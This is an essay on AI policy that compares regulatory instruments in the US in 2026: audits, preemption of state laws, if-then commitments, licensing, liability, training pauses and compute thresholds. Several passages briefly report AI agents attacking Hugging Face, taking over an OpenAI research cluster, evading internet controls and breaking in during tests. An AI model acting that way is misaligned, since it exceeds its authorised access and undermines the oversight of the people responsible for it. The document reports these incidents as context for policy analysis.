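A weakness of disclosure is that somebody has to check whether the disclosures are true. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included audits in a draft federal bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In exchange, it would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

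An auditor might check that a company ran the tests in its safety plan, repeat those tests, or judge whether they were good enough. In the pathogen example, only the last two would help much. A company could pass the first kind of audit by running the written biology exam in its plan, even if that exam shows little about laboratory work. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry group, said in December that legislators first need to decide what an audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Standards for aircraft engines and company accounts took decades to develop, and those for dangerous AI abilities barely exist.

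Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed parts of this problem. The first draft of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct. The first draft of SB 813 had the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and gave developers of certified systems some protection against lawsuits. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification. But if a certifier missed a danger, the victims might get less compensation, and certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

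If the danger is unreal, audits cost more than disclosure, mainly because few people are qualified to do them and each auditor has to learn a company's systems. But audits don't stop a company from releasing a harmless model. If the danger is real, audits can uncover a false claim or a missing safeguard, but they prevent a catastrophe only if somebody acts on the findings. No American law yet gives a regulator a clear power to hold back a frontier model until it is safe.

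| Law or bill | Evidence available to legislators | Cost to a developer if the danger is unreal | Protection if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Experts' warnings; no existing model was large enough to be covered | Tests and annual audits, and perhaps less willingness to publish weights | A court could stop a dangerous release, if officials learned of it in time |
| SB 53 | The 2025 expert report and developers' own tests | Reports and plans | Warnings, and some power to enforce a company's promises |
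| RAISE Act | Much the same as for SB 53 | Little beyond SB 53 | Faster warnings |
| June 2026 federal draft | Newer test results, but not yet the attack on Hugging Face | Two audits a year, partly offset by relief from state laws | Checks on companies' claims, but fewer state protections |

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a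 "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws.

None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But pressure can lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a milder one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

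Utah's experience is more relevant to catastrophic risks. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Such disclosure rules are among the mildest precautions available, but in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

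The main argument for a national rule is that fifty different ones would be expensive to follow. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much the group assumes state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, and Schruers's examples of conflicting rules concerned age checks on websites. State rules for frontier models conflict much less, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Utah bill require similar documents and a developer could reuse most of them.

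The heavier cost of a freeze is that states couldn't correct it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed switching to floor preemption, under which the federal rules would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A federal minimum would protect people in states without a law, but developers would still face different rules in stricter states. Courts might also have to decide whether a state law with tougher audits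 but slower reporting is "more protective".

### The voluntary accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

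The promises resemble what legislators have been trying to require, which suggests that companies don't find them very burdensome. But nobody can fine a company that breaks them. The accord also applies only to its signatories, and the firms least willing to take precautions are the least likely to sign. The accord is most useful if it gives auditors experience before audits become compulsory.

Four days earlier, the American government had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for exchanging information about AI incidents. The channel imposes almost no burden if no serious incident occurs. It could be valuable if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, because each government would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. It does not limit what either country builds. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site,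 complains that Trump rejected deeper cooperation and quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is a somewhat persuasive argument against sharing technology, but two countries can agree on limits or inspections without telling each other how to build a model.

### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after a group that favours light regulation spent $8 million against him.

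Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. More than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But this does not show that voters want rules against catastrophic risks in particular. Much of the anger was about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, describes them as an issue in key races, and 43 cities voted to restrict their construction. The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country.

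The election results of groups that spent money to influence AI policy are also hard to interpret. Public First, which favours stricter rules and has support from Anthropic, backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, backed 48, and 41 won, but many of those ran in safe seats.

A new law is still far from certain. The Senate generally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours much stricter rules, thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but overriding a veto would be hard. He expects more from hearings and from measures attached to bills that a president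 can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. None of the three panellists in December expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

More than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus cannot compel companies to answer questions, but committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees from January.

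### Was federal restraint proportionate after the incidents of 2026?

Defenders of the federal government can point out that the attacks by AI agents in 2026 did limited damage, and that permanent loss of control is still speculative. Licensing or a halt in training might help China, and would impose large, certain losses to prevent a harm of unknown probability. The companies also faced binding rules, since California already required safety plans and the EU began enforcing its duties in August. A federal mistake would affect the whole country and could last for years.

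Laws written in alarm might also be bad laws. Wiblin expects that after a worse incident, legislators who know little about AI would take over the debate, and the public might see interference with AI companies as good in itself. He concludes that experts should draft good laws now. But someone who favors restraint could argue from the same prediction that Congress should not legislate in the months after a frightening attack.

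Critics answer that the administration did more than wait. It opposed Utah's disclosure bill and tried to weaken state laws without offering binding federal rules in their place. Waiting for better evidence also has little value if regulators don't get the reports and independent tests they would learn from. Wiblin complains that the public still hasn't heard the full story of an incident in which AI agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. If Congress decides that the evidence is too weak to justify a restriction, it has more reason to require companies to disclose what they know.

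The Common Dreams article calls for a federal licence before a frontier developer can sell shares to the public, with independent tests and a power to halt training, because nobody could pay compensation for an existential catastrophe. These measures go much further than the evidence supports. The licence would also not cover a dangerous developer that stayed private.

But the article identifies a cost of waiting that defenders of restraint tend to leave out. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it (roughly $414 billion). A company that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them loses more from every month of a pause. As these commitments grow, a mistaken restriction will cost more, and companies and their investors will fight even a justified one harder.

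The incidents did not by themselves justify licensing or a halt in training, so federal restraint on those was defensible. The opposition to reporting and disclosure rules is much harder to defend, because such rules burden frontier developers very little if the danger is not real, and the unauthorised behaviour they would reveal is no longer speculative.

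## Which kinds of restriction give the most protection for their cost?

Rules that reveal what AI models can do, and rules that apply only once a danger appears, generally give the most protection for their cost. Licensing and pauses could prevent more harm, but they cost far more if the danger isn't real. The table compares seven instruments, assuming a government mandates and enforces each one. Entries in italics are judgements. The others rest on evidence or follow from how the instrument works.

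| Instrument | Risk removed if the fear is right | Cost if it is wrong | Ease of reversal | Information gained | Exposure to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and disclosure | *Low* | Low | *Easy* | *Medium* | Low |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | *Low to medium* | Low for the largest developers | *Easy* | High | *Low* |
| If-then commitments | *Medium to high* | Low unless tests find the danger | *Easy* | *Medium* | *Low until they apply* |
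| Limited release | *Medium for misuse, low for loss of control* | *Medium* | Easy to widen, but impossible to narrow once weights are public | *Medium* | *Medium* |
| Licensing | *High if officials can judge a model* | *High* | *Hard* | *Medium* | *Medium to high* |
| Liability and insurance | *Low for catastrophes* | *Low* | *Fairly easy* | *Low* | *Low* |
| Pause in training | *High if worldwide, uncertain if national* | *High if long* | Easy to end, but lost time doesn't come back | *Medium* | *High if national* |

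A restriction's value also depends on what is already in place. Suppose a danger has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. An if-then rule would prevent 60% of that harm and cost $100 million, while licensing would prevent 80% and cost $500 million. Either would be better than nothing, but replacing the if-then rule with licensing would prevent only another $200 million of expected harm and cost another $400 million.

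### Reports, audits and embedded evaluators

Disclosure imposes little burden, but a company can comply without revealing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values the risk reports that AI companies publish because they often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. He doubts a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them.

Somebody independent therefore has to check the reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator. A yearly audit can still miss problems in a system that changes every day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators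 sometimes place inside banks.

Embedded evaluators don't delay a harmless model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, but according to thezvi, they have not granted all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Anthropic can easily afford the $200 million a year, which is about 0.3% of its annualised revenue as reported in August, but the contract gives Accenture a strong reason not to offend its customer. A regulator could remove much of this conflict of interest by charging every frontier developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

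### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as The American Conservative points out, so he has an interest in how people judge the company's promises.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example close to the pathogen case. If a model could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only in ways that keep even determined users from getting that advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

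People who expect the danger soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept a rule that requires safeguards only when tests find a dangerous ability, because the second group expects to pay for little more than the tests. Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million a year and the tests $10 million, and there is a 10% chance that this year's model has the ability. Requiring the safeguards for every model costs $200 million, while requiring them only when tests find the ability costs about $30 million on average. But if the tests miss one dangerous model in five, the cheaper rule loses a fifth of the protection.

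The weakness of this approach is that dangerous abilities are hard to test for. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow that. Researchers can instead use a harmless microbe that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests use easier questions about biology or chemistry. A model that fails these tests is probably safe in this respect, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A model may also do better than its test results suggest if it is given different prompts, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that the safeguards apply when a model seems close to the dangerous ability. Widening the margin catches more dangerous models but also increases the number of harmless ones that are restricted.

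In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky argues that companies should adopt such commitments before anyone can justify them rigorously. He recommends treating them like the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds faults. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and he dislikes proposals either to halt AI or to leave it unregulated until its risk management matures. He wants critics to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

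A company can also weaken its commitments. In 2024 Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this exception, since a lone pause may achieve little if a less careful rival continues. But it removes the promise when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

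OpenAI's 2024 framework allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical". In September 2026 the company classified GPT-6 Astra as a critical risk for cyberattacks and began releasing it two days later, with its full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The release may have been consistent with the earlier rule, because safeguards could have lowered the risk enough, but OpenAI made that judgement about its own product.

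*retroactive if then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, and that models have since shown it or come close. Nobody made that promise, and it is easy to choose a threshold in hindsight. Still, the example shows how people can get used to a warning sign. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the threshold in advance and requiring public reasons for any change.

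### Limited release and licensing

Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Such a restriction helps while defenders are ahead of attackers, and the developer can widen access later. It does little to limit how the company uses the model internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

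Licensing lets the state decide whether an AI system can be released. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes it in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to understand, that the industry and its opponents would both pressure the agency, and that a licence would give officials too much power over something so widely used. The first argument is much weaker against a licence that covers only the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

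Ball would make transparency rules national and pay government scientists to test models for threats to national security. He would also create a network of private organisations to check whether developers' safeguards work as claimed. Specialists could build expertise this way without a large new bureaucracy. But the private organisations could not stop a release if they found that a safeguard had failed.

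A government can have the power to block releases without requiring a licence for every model. Suppose 50 new models a year would each be worth $100 million a month to users, and licensing delays each one by a month. Licensing then costs users $5 billion a year in lost benefits, while a power to block releases costs $500 million if officials use it to delay only five suspicious models for a month. But the blocking power requires officials to notice a dangerous model in time, whereas under licensing the developer has to wait for their approval.

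Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI development. They would put the main defences outside the models, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Such defences also work against foreign models and models with public weights, so displacement does not weaken them. They remain useful even if AI turns out to be harmless, because people also attack computers without AI. But resilience works only if society survives the first failure and can respond, so it offers little against a permanent loss of control. It also takes time to build, and a restriction can provide that time. The limited release of Mythos kept a dangerous tool from most attackers while companies strengthened their defences.

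### Liability and insurance

Kolt (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that developers have too little reason to prevent harm that spreads across society, because they don't pay for it. Making them pay compensation would help. Amodei would keep companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

Liability works badly for the largest harms because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $500 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. It would save society $500 million on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose, the safeguard saves it just $50 million on average, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

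Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies they cover. But insurers normally limit what they will pay, and they set prices from past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. Liability and insurance are therefore better suited to harms like the attack on Hugging Face, with an identifiable victim and damage that can be estimated.

### The pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop some of its training, five months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The table lists the main pauses that followed, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reports by Axios, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards, and pretraining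 is the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of data.

| Company and date | What it paused | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, announced in August | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Followed break-ins by Claude models during tests |
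| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools | No end date announced | An agent that evaded internet controls, or earlier probing of US government sites; reports differ |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

These pauses show that a company can stop part of its work quickly and start again. They were also narrow. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic continued small-scale research during its November delay. Each company decided what to stop and when the danger had passed.

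Neither company appears to have published what its pauses cost. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Customers kept their existing models, so most of the cost will come later, when the next model reaches them late.

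Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act as agents and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack computers. This is a good reason to use existing models in safety research, but it doesn't show how much a month of that research reduces the risk.

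### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei's September essay calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It proposes starting with embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI's growing role in AI research has made progress much faster since the summer, and because he fears that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

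In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five elements:

- risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- compulsory tests and audits, with a power for officials to block training, internal use or release;
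- embedded evaluators at every frontier developer;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors;
- a power to stop models that reach a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which a new model may still do safety research. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling every 4.2 months. Fourteen days is about a tenth of that time, so the trial will slow progress very little, but it gives researchers some time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

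A rule like this is hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators could check compliance, but only in countries that admitted them, and China has shown little interest so far. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Xi Jinping called the September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Trump also rejected a slowdown.

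Many critics suspect the plan serves Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would crush new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

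A rule that slows everybody equally benefits whichever company is ahead. But the legislation Amodei proposes would exempt smaller companies, let states adopt stricter rules and leave developers open to lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection from new rivals and legal claims would be unlikely to ask for this. Amodei's interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the evaluators or set the thresholds.

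Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the fear is wrong, a permanent ban would give up every benefit that only such systems could provide, so it needs much stronger evidence than a 60-day wait does.

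### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between companies to produce less is a standard example. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the outcome would depend largely on which of two tests a court applied. If the court saw only a limit on output, the agreement would be illegal whatever its purpose, and a safety argument would be very unlikely to save it. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", the court would weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

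Companies face much less antitrust risk if they share the cost of safety research while each sets its own timetable. Embedded evaluators don't require competitors to agree on anything. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so Amodei has suggested government mediation or a waiver.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would save the companies money even if the danger were imaginary. The Financial Times column in The Irish Times also suggests that the companies may just want relief from a very expensive race. It describes Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin's proposal for a presidential working group on AI, modelled on one for financial markets that brings competitors together without raising competition concerns.

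Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators must also decide which models a rule covers. A compute threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much computation it will use. Compute is also a reasonable first guide to a model's ability. Ball observes that Mythos was about as capable as its size and computing power would suggest.

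Training computation becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's. Meanwhile, cheaper computation brings a growing number of harmless models above those thresholds. Developers can also add abilities after training, without increasing training computation, by giving a model tools or more time to work on a problem.

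Diario TI reports that Amodei would rather have a qualified agency set thresholds based on what a model can do. Such thresholds track the danger more closely, but someone has to test each model, and tests of a finished model come too late to prevent an accident during training.

Thresholds based on computation and thresholds based on test results work best together. An agency can use computation to choose which models to test, and the results to decide which need safeguards. If a thorough test costs $5 million, testing 500 models would cost $2.5 billion, while testing only the 20 that used the most computation would cost $100 million. The agency should also test a few models below the compute threshold each year. If one proves dangerous, the threshold is too high.

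### Sandboxes and expiry dates

In Kaivanto's model, the limits that a regulatory sandbox puts on users and time keep the possible harm small enough that it is better to wait and learn than to ban the product or approve it outright. A regulator could let 500 pupils use an AI tutor for a term, count its mistakes and estimate the harm they would cause across the country.

This doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses, and without that list the regulator can't estimate how bad either kind of mistake would be. Kaivanto distinguishes careless users, well-behaved ones and malicious ones, who may also take over a careless user's account or combine several AI tools. People can run some models on their own computers, out of the regulator's sight and across borders. Even a few users could do great harm, since a single person could start an epidemic. Kaivanto leaves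 open whether sandboxes for general-purpose models could rest on some other theory.

Time limits can be useful outside sandboxes. A review date obliges officials to reconsider a rule but leaves it in force if they do nothing, while an expiry date ends the rule unless they renew it. Disclosure rules should generally have review dates, because keeping one too long does little harm. Expiry dates are better for delays and pauses, which become more burdensome the longer they last. But legislators may fail to renew a restriction because they are deadlocked, so an agency should be able to extend it if specified evidence of danger appears.

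Review dates also have to match how fast the technology changes. If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about sevenfold between yearly reviews. Permissions can expire too, and Kaivanto includes time-limited approval among the ways to keep possible harm small. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, but a developer can't recall published weights when the permission expires.

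In the pathogen example, the regulator could set the six-month delay to end automatically unless a new laboratory trial found that the model gave novices substantial help. The company would have a reason to cooperate with the trial if refusing extended the delay.
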